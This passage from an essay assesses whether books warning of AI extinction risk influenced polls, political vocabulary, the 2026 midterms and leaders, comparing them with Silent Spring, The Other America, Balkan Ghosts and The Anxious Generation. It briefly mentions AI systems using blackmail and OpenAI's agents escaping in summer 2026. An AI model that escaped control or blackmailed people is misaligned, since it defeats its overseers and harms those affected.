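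Far more people probably encountered the argument through interviews than through reviews. MIRI lists Yudkowsky and Soares's appearances with the science broadcaster Hank Green, the podcaster Sam Harris and the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, and says such appearances have had millions of views. That number is plausible, but views are a poor measure of persuasion, because one person can account for several and a platform may count someone who watches for a few seconds. Still, if only 5 million views were real and each viewer watched five times, a million people would have watched, ten times the number of buyers in the example above.

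These audiences heard a much shorter argument than the one in the book. For example, in Good Morning America's *New book claims superintelligent AI development is racing toward global catastrophe* (2025), an ABC News report from three days after publication, Soares explained behaviour such as blackmail using the book's idea that companies grow their AI systems. He compared a conflict with superintelligence to a high-school football team playing professionals, where nobody could predict the plays but everybody would know who was going to win. Yudkowsky added that nobody has the technical ability to make an AI that wants to help people. The report leaves out why training would give a machine strange goals, the step that critics of the book dispute most. A viewer could easily have remembered the football comparison and the alarming title without learning enough to judge whether either was right.

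Interviewers kept inviting the authors in 2026. In June MIRI reported that a clip from Soares's talk in a Harvard series on science books had gone viral on TikTok, and that a survey of views on existential risk before and after the talk showed that it had an effect. The survey is weak evidence even for that audience, because people who choose to attend a talk on AI danger are already interested and their answers right after it may not last. Soares also appeared with Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, at a CNBC summit for chief executives. Appearing before executives in person is probably a rarer opportunity for most campaigners than a podcast.

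These audiences were only partly due to the book, since Yudkowsky could draw large ones without it. In 2023, two years before it came out, he argued for shutting down advanced AI development in a TIME essay and a TED talk. He also appears in *The AI Doc*, a documentary by Daniel Roher shown at Sundance and SXSW. MIRI says it had no part in making the film, although the director interviewed two of its staff. The book gave producers a topical reason to invite its authors, and MIRI's publicity work in 2025 secured the bookings. AI was in the news so much that it is impossible to say how many of the invitations would have come anyway.

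Bostrom had expected publicity to achieve much less. He told Thornhill in 2016 that the public debate had come a long way from science-fiction stories about robots taking over, partly because of his own intervention. But he did not think "just ringing the bell and screaming" was what the world needed, and he considered it too early for governments to regulate AI.

### Polls before and after the books

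Polls can show whether opinion shifted after a book only if a pollster asks the same question before and after, because wording alone makes a large difference. In January 2023, 55% of Americans polled by Monmouth University were very or somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In April, 46% of those polled by YouGov were very or somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI would cause the end of the human race on Earth. Because the questions differed, the nine-point gap does not establish that worry fell over those three months.

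The table shows three repeated survey questions beside the main events. In the third, the Pew Research Center asks whether people are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, a broader subject than extinction.

| Date | Event | Poll result among American adults |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | *Superintelligence* | |
| April 2015 | | Monmouth: 44% worried about a threat to human existence |
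| October 2019 | *Human Compatible* | |
| October 2020 | *The Alignment Problem* | |
| November 2021 | | Pew: 37% more concerned than excited |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | |
| December 2022 | | Pew: 38% |
| January 2023 | | Monmouth: 55% |
| April 2023 | | YouGov: 46% concerned about the end of the human race |
| May 2023 | Statement on extinction signed by Hinton and Bengio | |
| August 2023 | | Pew: 52% |
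| August 2024 | | Pew: 51% |
| June 2025 | | Pew: 50%; YouGov: about 43% |
| September 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | |
| September 2026 | Coxon's warning | |

The only sharp change visible is in Pew's figure, which rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023 and then stayed almost flat for two years. None of the four books came out in those eight months. ChatGPT had appeared just before, OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4 in March, and the statement on extinction followed in May. The Monmouth and YouGov figures from early 2023 show that many people were worried about extinction before the statement, so the statement cannot have started the alarm, though it may have helped sustain it.

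The effect of *Superintelligence* on public opinion is harder to judge, because Monmouth did not ask its question about human existence until nine months after the book came out. Pollsters have also repeated an older question about whether AI will do more good than harm. About one American in five expected more good than harm in 1987, compared with about one in ten in Monmouth's 2015 and 2023 polls. Americans therefore became less hopeful about AI at some point between 1987 and 2015, but those polls are too far apart to attribute the change to a book published near the end of that period.

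The 11-point rise in concern about AI's threat to human existence that Monmouth found between 2015 and 2023 has a similar problem. In those eight years, *Life 3.0*, Russell's book and Christian's were published, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go in 2016, and ChatGPT had its first two months. General concern stayed flat in Pew's polling from 2021 to the end of 2022, which suggests that Russell's and Christian's books had no large delayed effect on it in those years, though Pew did not ask about extinction.

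The books could still have influenced the public through experts. Bengio, who credits *Human Compatible* with starting his change of mind, was a lead signatory of the May 2023 statement, which newspapers around the world reported. If the statement kept some people worried, Russell's book had a little influence on people who had never heard of him, though the polls cannot show how much.

A useful test of the effect of *If Anyone Builds It* would compare the figures from June 2025, three months before publication, with answers to the same questions in the last months of 2025. Later answers could also reflect other events, because OpenAI's agents escaped in the summer of 2026 and Coxon issued his warning in September. A rise that appeared only after those events would be very weak evidence of the book's influence.

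A single poll taken after publication cannot show whether public opinion changed. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a survey in which nearly two-thirds of Americans said superhuman AI should not be developed until scientists prove it safe, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for a ban, which is one reason for caution, but the bigger problem is that there is no earlier result from the same question to compare it with.

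Even a well-timed pair of polls would probably miss a realistic effect. When about half of the public holds a view, the margin of error for a poll of 1,000 people is about 3 points. For the difference between two such polls, the margins combine:

√(3.1² + 3.1²) ≈ 4.4 points

A shift of 4.4 points is nearly 12 million American adults, more than a hundred times the 100,000 copies in the earlier example. Polls can detect the effect of a product like ChatGPT, which people used themselves and heard about constantly. They cannot distinguish a book that persuaded nobody from one that persuaded half a million people, even though the second would be an enormous success.

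These poll questions also do not measure how important people consider AI risk relative to other issues. Someone can tell a pollster that AI might end humanity and still vote only on food prices.

### How the word "superintelligence" spread

The argument's vocabulary has spread much further than the books. Bostrom's 2014 book made the word "superintelligence" familiar outside a small circle of philosophers and technologists, and people in the AI industry knew the book well. Bostrom did not invent the word. He had used it in the title of a 1998 paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, and Good had written about an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965.

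| Who used the word | When | What they meant by it |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 2014 | A mind far better than people at nearly everything, which could destroy them |
| Ilya Sutskever, in the name of his company Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | The one product the company exists to build, safely |
| Mark Zuckerberg, for Meta's Superintelligence Labs | Summer 2025 | A personal assistant to help each user reach their own goals |
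| Sanders and Casar, in their bill | September 2026 | A system that matches people across a broad range of tasks, or could overthrow the government |
| President Trump | September 2026 | A better name for AI, and a race to win |

Sutskever's company is the most likely of these to have been influenced by Bostrom. Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI, had debated the kind of scenario Bostrom describes by email in January 2016, and the name Safe Superintelligence refers to both the danger and the need for safety. Zuckerberg, by contrast, had dismissed Musk's fears as hysterical in 2016, and by 2025 he was using the word "superintelligence" to advertise a product. Microsoft set up its own superintelligence team later that year.

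The timing also counts against the idea that the book led directly to the companies' use of "superintelligence". OpenAI's official blog first used the word in 2023, nine years after Bostrom's book was published, and the companies named after it were founded later. By then chatbots could hold a conversation and write software, which made "artificial general intelligence" sound close and gave companies competing for investors and staff a reason to promise something beyond it. Bostrom had supplied a word for this in the title of a book that warned about it, though the companies might have found another without him.

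In Washington, use of the word had even less connection to the book. Trump has largely brushed off concerns about the speed of AI development and insists that the country must not fall behind China, according to *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026), a report by the Miami television station WPLG. The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The name was probably inspired more by the Space Force, the military branch that Trump created in his first term, than by any philosopher. His stated objection to the word "artificial", that it sounds fake, is about branding and has nothing to do with books on AI risk.

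A rarer phrase would be better evidence of influence. MIRI says that core ideas from *If Anyone Builds It*, such as "grown, not crafted", are increasingly part of public discussion. But in April 2025, five months before the book was published, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that AI systems are "grown more than they are built", and attributed the idea to his co-founder Chris Olah. A senator who says companies grow their AI may have got the idea from Soares, from Amodei or from a briefing by someone who had read both. Tracing it to the book would require finding the exact words "grown, not crafted" in a speech, and then ruling out that the speaker got them from news reports that quoted the authors.

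### AI in the 2026 midterms

If public concern about AI affects politicians, their election promises should reflect it. In the November 2026 midterms, AI was a prominent issue for the first time. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on lost jobs, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. The firm expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

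None of those three subjects is the main concern of Bostrom, Russell, or Yudkowsky and Soares. The subjects are much closer to the everyday harms that Trippenbach and colleagues found most effective in message tests, and voters already knew about their electricity bills without reading a book. Christian's book comes nearest, but the hiring software and bail algorithms it discusses were not prominent in the campaigns either.

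The extinction warnings reached the campaign through Coxon's post, and the speed of Congress's response suggests that politicians believed voters were paying attention. They may have believed this because of a year of interviews and news reports, to which the book had contributed, or simply because of a summer of alarming incidents. WPLG's report began with Coxon and then covered the escape of OpenAI's agents a few weeks before, which fairly represents what a viewer in Miami had heard by then.

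It is less clear that concern about AI changed how anyone voted. The newsletter Transformer concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not appear to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But it found that campaign groups backed by the AI industry had done poorly and groups favouring safety rules had done well. Politicians will notice that, and those who expect the industry to spend millions against them may now be less afraid of it.

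However, the Democrats won by wide margins, and in a year like that a campaign group's success depends heavily on which party's candidates it supported. A fairer test would compare candidates of the same party in similar districts who did and did not make promises about AI. Transformer also wrote that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Members who first raised AI during the campaign will have to decide in 2027 whether to vote for such a bill, and their votes will be better evidence of a change in Congress than their statements in September.

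## Earlier books that reached political leaders

Polls can't detect a book's influence on a single reader, even a president, but for older books historians can look for it in transcripts, committee reports and memoirs. Four books are famous for having influenced a political leader. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) attacked the careless use of pesticides, and Michael Harrington's *The Other America* (1962) described poverty in the United States. Robert Kaplan's *Balkan Ghosts* (1993) is a travel book about south-eastern Europe, and Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* (2024) blames smartphones and social media for harming children. In the popular story about each, a leader or someone close to him read the book, and policy followed. The records support some of these stories better than others, and they complicate all four.

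### *Silent Spring*

In the usual version, told by Carson's biographer Souder (2012) in *The Carson Effect*, a reporter asked President Kennedy about pesticides at a press conference on 29 August 1962, and Kennedy mentioned "Miss Carson's book". The next day he appointed his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to head a commission on the book's claims.

Richard Garwin, a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee, had taken up the matter weeks earlier. *The New Yorker* printed three long excerpts in June, and *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, a chapter on how scientists advise the White House, reports that Garwin handed out copies at the committee's next monthly meeting and pressed for an independent study. Wiesner, who chaired the committee, set one up some months later, after Kennedy had expressed concern, and chose Colin MacLeod, a professor of medicine, to head the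 panel.

The press conference is still good evidence. In The American Presidency Project's transcript, *The President's News Conference* (1962), the reporter asks about the insecticide DDT without mentioning Carson, and Kennedy brings her up himself. The book was not due out for another month, so he must have been thinking of the excerpts or an advance copy. Audubon's *Rachel Carson and JFK, an Environmental Tag Team* states that Kennedy and his wife read the *New Yorker* excerpt, but gives no source. Kennedy also said that government departments were "already" looking into pesticides, so he did not credit the book with all of their work.

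MacLeod's panel worked for eight months. Agriculture Department staff refused to discuss the drawbacks of particular pesticides. Carson spent nearly a day with the panel, and its members found her more moderate than her book. In *Use of Pesticides* (1963), published by the President's Science Advisory Committee, the panel accepted that farmers needed pesticides but wanted to eliminate toxic ones that persist in the environment. Kennedy wrote at the front of the report that he had already asked the agencies to carry out its recommendations. Time magazine reported that there was little doubt Carson was the reason for the study. The panel named her only once, when it wrote that before her book "people were generally unaware of the toxicity of pesticides". No official report has yet credited one of the AI books in this way.

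The National Academy of Sciences' existing pesticide committees give a rough idea of what the government would have done without Carson. I. L. Baldwin, who chaired one of them, reviewed *Silent Spring* in *Science* and recommended the committees' reports as more careful. *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* describes those reports as brief, superficial and undocumented. The report from Baldwin's committee gave two pages to the wildlife killed by farm pesticides. The committees published only what all their members agreed on, and some members had close ties to manufacturers. The chapter concludes that, without *Silent Spring*, the government would probably have kept relying on such advice. The scientists Wiesner convened differed from the committees in other ways, but he convened them because of the concern Carson had aroused.

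The book's connection to later reforms becomes weaker over time, as Environment & Society Portal's *The US Federal Government Responds* makes clear.

| Step | Connection to the book | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Study by Kennedy's advisers, 1962–63 | Garwin handed out the excerpts, and Kennedy named the book | Earlier disputes over government spraying |
| Senate hearings, from May 1963 | Senator Abraham Ribicoff announced them the day after CBS showed a documentary about the book | Public fear of fallout from nuclear tests |
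| Campaign to end "protest registration" | Kennedy's panel recommended it | The Agriculture Department already objected to the practice |
| Environmental Protection Agency, 1970, and its decision to stop licensing DDT, 1972 | The book had made DDT the centre of the debate | An oil spill, a river fire, the first Earth Day and years of work by campaigners |

Protest registration let a manufacturer sell a pesticide that the Agriculture Department had refused to approve, with no warning to buyers on the label. The agriculture secretary told the U.S. Senate hearings that he strongly supported ending the practice. His department had held that view before the panel reported, so the book probably did more to make the change urgent than to suggest it.

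Many Americans were also worried about pesticides before they had heard of *Silent Spring*. *Rhetoric and Response* (Mart, 2010) describes two huge government spraying campaigns in 1957, which killed fish and birds and led to protests and a lawsuit. Two years later, shoppers boycotted cranberries after a cancer-causing weedkiller turned up in part of the crop.

Carson had political connections too. In 1960 she served on a Democratic Party advisory committee and met Jacqueline Kennedy, according to Audubon. A U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service photograph shows her with Stewart Udall, the interior secretary, at a White House conference in May 1962, before the excerpts ran. The Environment & Society Portal calls Udall "an immediate convert", but he was already a natural ally. Carson's agent sent proofs to eminent people before publication so that critics could not dismiss her as a crackpot. MIRI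 used much the same method with Bernanke and the former security officials.

Even this success was limited. Mart points out that American farmers' use of pesticides doubled by 1994. She argues that reviewers and supporters made it easier to leave the wider system alone by stressing Carson's most moderate point, that people should stop misusing pesticides.

### *The Other America*

Michael Harrington's *The Other America*, published in March 1962, argued that more than 40 million Americans, about one in four, were poor, and that most other Americans did not see them. Muckraker Farm, a website, repeats the common claim that the book spurred many of the federal programmes known as the War on Poverty.

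Accounts of how Michael Harrington's *The Other America* reached Kennedy usually involve a long essay on the book by the critic Dwight Macdonald, published in *The New Yorker* in January 1963. The American Prospect's *Wayback Machine* says outright that Kennedy got the idea for the War on Poverty from it. The journalist Ezra Klein wrote that American social policy might have been quite different if Kennedy had missed that issue. Emdashes' *Did The New Yorker Really Spark the War on Poverty?* quotes Klein's remark and asks whether it is true.

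The most specific evidence is a report in Smithsonian Magazine's *How a New Yorker Article Launched the First Shot in the War* that Walter Heller, Kennedy's chief economic adviser, gave Kennedy a copy. The report comes directly after a sentence about the essay, so Heller probably gave him the essay rather than the book. This is the weakest kind of evidence, since owning a copy only makes reading possible. Hamilton College's *Historian Shines Light on Man Who Make the Invisible Poor Visible* states that the book's truths "could not escape the attention" of Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, but it doesn't say that either man read it.

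Kennedy had other reasons to care about poverty. He had campaigned among unemployed miners in West Virginia in 1960, and in 1961 he signed a law to bring jobs to depressed regions. He was killed in November 1963, and Johnson declared war on poverty two months later and got the main law through Congress. Kennedy's reading cannot explain why Johnson put so much effort into the programme. Keefe (2010) still concludes that Macdonald's essay had an important effect on legislation, but as one of many social and political influences.

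If Kennedy did read Macdonald's essay, he got more than a summary of Harrington's book. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the essay digested a whole field of academic research on poverty for general readers. A foundation reprinted the essay, *Our Invisible Poor*, as a pamphlet and gave up to 100 copies to anyone who asked. *The Other America* sold 70,000 copies in the year after the essay appeared, so the essay also helped the book. The credit can't sensibly be divided between the two writers, because Macdonald could not have written the essay without Harrington's book, which might never have reached the White House without Macdonald.

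Kennedy might truthfully have told a researcher that he had not read *The Other America*, even if its argument had moved him. An official who knows Bostrom's argument only from the blog Wait But Why could give the same answer about Bostrom's book. Summaries, such as the short television report on Yudkowsky and Soares, also include only what their writers choose to keep.

### *Balkan Ghosts*

In the spring of 1993, with Bosnia at war, President Clinton considered a policy called "lift and strike", which meant lifting the arms embargo that kept weapons from the Bosnian government and bombing Bosnian Serb forces. He did not go ahead. The journalist Elizabeth Drew reported that he hesitated partly because of *Balkan Ghosts*. The book describes the region's history of ethnic hatred in grim terms, and a reader could easily conclude that outsiders had no hope of stopping the killing.

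Kaplan doubted the story. In *After 'Balkan Ghosts'*, published by the Washington Examiner, he wrote that he finished the book in January 1991, before the fighting began. Only four of its nineteen chapters deal with the former Yugoslavia, and none is about Bosnia. He had also publicly supported lift and strike since the first half of 1993. He thought it more likely that Clinton was looking for an excuse, and that the book "supplies handy ammunition whenever inaction is the policy".

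Kaplan is not neutral, because nobody wants to be blamed for a president's failure to stop mass murder, and he could not know what Clinton was thinking. His account and Drew's could also both be partly true. If Clinton was already reluctant, the book might have confirmed his fears and made him harder to persuade. That would be a much smaller effect than turning a determined president into a hesitant one.

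There are good explanations that do not involve the book. Britain and France opposed the plan, and their peacekeepers in Bosnia would have been exposed to retaliation. A review in The New York Review of Books describes a memoir by David Owen, an international mediator in the war, as a detailed indictment of the "drift and delusion" in American policy. Owen thought all sides deserved criticism, a view he could form from his own negotiations. Clinton would have heard similar opinions from many people without reading Kaplan.

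This case has the weakest evidence of the four. To support the story, a historian would need notes from that spring showing that Clinton favoured air strikes before he read the book and opposed them afterwards. A sensible place to start would be the CIA's *Bosnia, Intelligence, and the Clinton Presidency*, which contains Clinton's own account of ending the war and documents from the period. By the time Kaplan replied to Drew, Clinton had decided to send troops to enforce a peace agreement, so any effect of the book had not lasted. If Drew was right, Clinton also drew a conclusion from the book that its author opposed, as Altman may have done with *Superintelligence*.

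### *The Anxious Generation*

In November 2024 the Australian parliament voted to bar children under 16 from social media. The next day Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, told reporters that the idea had begun with his wife, Annabel, who had read Haidt's book. He remembered her saying, "You've got to read this book and you've got to do something about it," according to The Star's *Australian social media ban started with call to act by politician's wife* (2024).

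South Western Times' *SA Premier Peter Malinauskas says wife Annabel pushed him to ban social* reports an earlier version of the story, from that October, in which she used stronger language. He repeated it in CBS News' *Australia's new social media ban for kids started with a mom saying*, after the ban took effect in December 2025. The wording changes but the main facts do not, and he first told the story within months of the conversation, so it is much better evidence than Musk's memories of Larry Page after eleven years. The story also suits a politician, since it presents him as a father rather than a man looking for a popular policy. He may have acted mainly on his wife's account of the book.

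In May 2024 the premier's government defended the plan in parliament by citing its ban on phones in schools, which it credited with a 29% fall in school violence (Parliament of South Australia, 2024). It asked Robert French, a former chief justice of Australia's highest court, to work out how a law could operate. In September he delivered a 276-page report, and Malinauskas briefed the prime minister and the other state leaders on the proposal, according to the Premier of South Australia's *Premier welcomes national support for social media ban for children*. Based on the Premier of South Australia's *Federal Parliament passes social media ban for children under 16*, the national bill followed French's draft.

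Pressure for such a law predated the book. South Australia already had its school phone ban, the US surgeon general had warned about social media in 2023, and lawmakers from Florida to France were trying to restrict children's access. When the federal government took up the idea in September 2024, a member of the Parliament of South Australia noted that both main parties in Canberra supported it. In *SA social media ban*, the digital-rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia dismissed the early plan as a show because platforms already set a minimum age of 13. This criticism understates the final law, which raised the age to 16 and, according to CNN's Humayun, covers ten platforms.

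Sixteen is also the age that Haidt recommends, so the book offered a leader a specific rule as well as a reason to worry. Its most likely effect was on timing, because it prompted one state to commission a draft that the federal government could use a few months later. Many politicians already wanted to do something, so without the book Australia might well still have acted, but later or more cautiously.

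### What the cases have in common

| Book | Who brought it to the leader | Action available | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Silent Spring* | Garwin, though Kennedy may also have read the excerpts himself | A study by an existing committee | Press conference transcript and official report |
| *The Other America* | Heller, probably with Macdonald's essay | Federal programmes for the poor | A report that Kennedy received a copy |
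| *Balkan Ghosts* | Unknown | Leaving policy unchanged | A journalist's report that the author doubts |
| *The Anxious Generation* | The premier's wife | A minimum age for social media | The premier's own repeated account |

In the three cases with a known intermediary, the leader already trusted the person who brought the book. This fits the experiment in which policymakers gave a lot of weight to a local expert's recommendation. It also suggests that one adviser who has finished *Human Compatible* could have more influence than a copy in every congressional office. Two of the books probably reached the White House as magazine articles short enough to read in an evening.

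Each leader could also respond without winning a large political fight. Kennedy could order a study without anyone's permission, Malinauskas could commission a draft law, and Clinton could wait. No single leader could deliver the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want. Sherman's research bill is closer in scale to Kennedy's first step, but Sherman was convinced of the danger long before the book came out.

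*The Other America* began a public discussion of poverty, according to Keefe, but public concern came before *Silent Spring* and *The Anxious Generation*. That earlier concern makes the influence of those two books harder to measure, but it may also have made their influence possible, because few politicians will take on an industry over a danger that voters have never heard of. The summer of 2026 may have raised similar concern about AI, as the cranberry scare did for Carson. If so, *If Anyone Builds It* could still have a delayed effect, as Bengio says *Human Compatible* had on him.

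These patterns come from famous successes, which are a biased sample. Historians rarely write about a book that an adviser gave to a president who never read it. Suppose that 200 books in a decade warn of some public danger, and 104 of them have a trusted intermediary's help in reaching a leader. If four of those 104 move a leader and none of the other 96 do, the chance of success with an intermediary is about 4%. Anyone who studied only the four successes would conclude that the intermediary explained their success.

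Good stories about books also tend to persist without good evidence. When Carson testified in June 1963, Ribicoff greeted her as "the lady who started all this", echoing what Abraham Lincoln supposedly said to Harriet Beecher Stowe, whose novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin* attacked slavery. Historians have found no record from Lincoln's lifetime that he said it.

A fairer study would choose its books before knowing which ones succeeded. *Silent Spring* was the Book-of-the-Month Club's selection for October 1962. A historian could take every main selection from that decade that warned of a public danger and search the presidential archives for each title. Most would probably not appear, but the share that did would be a much better guide to a new book's prospects than the story of Carson and Kennedy.
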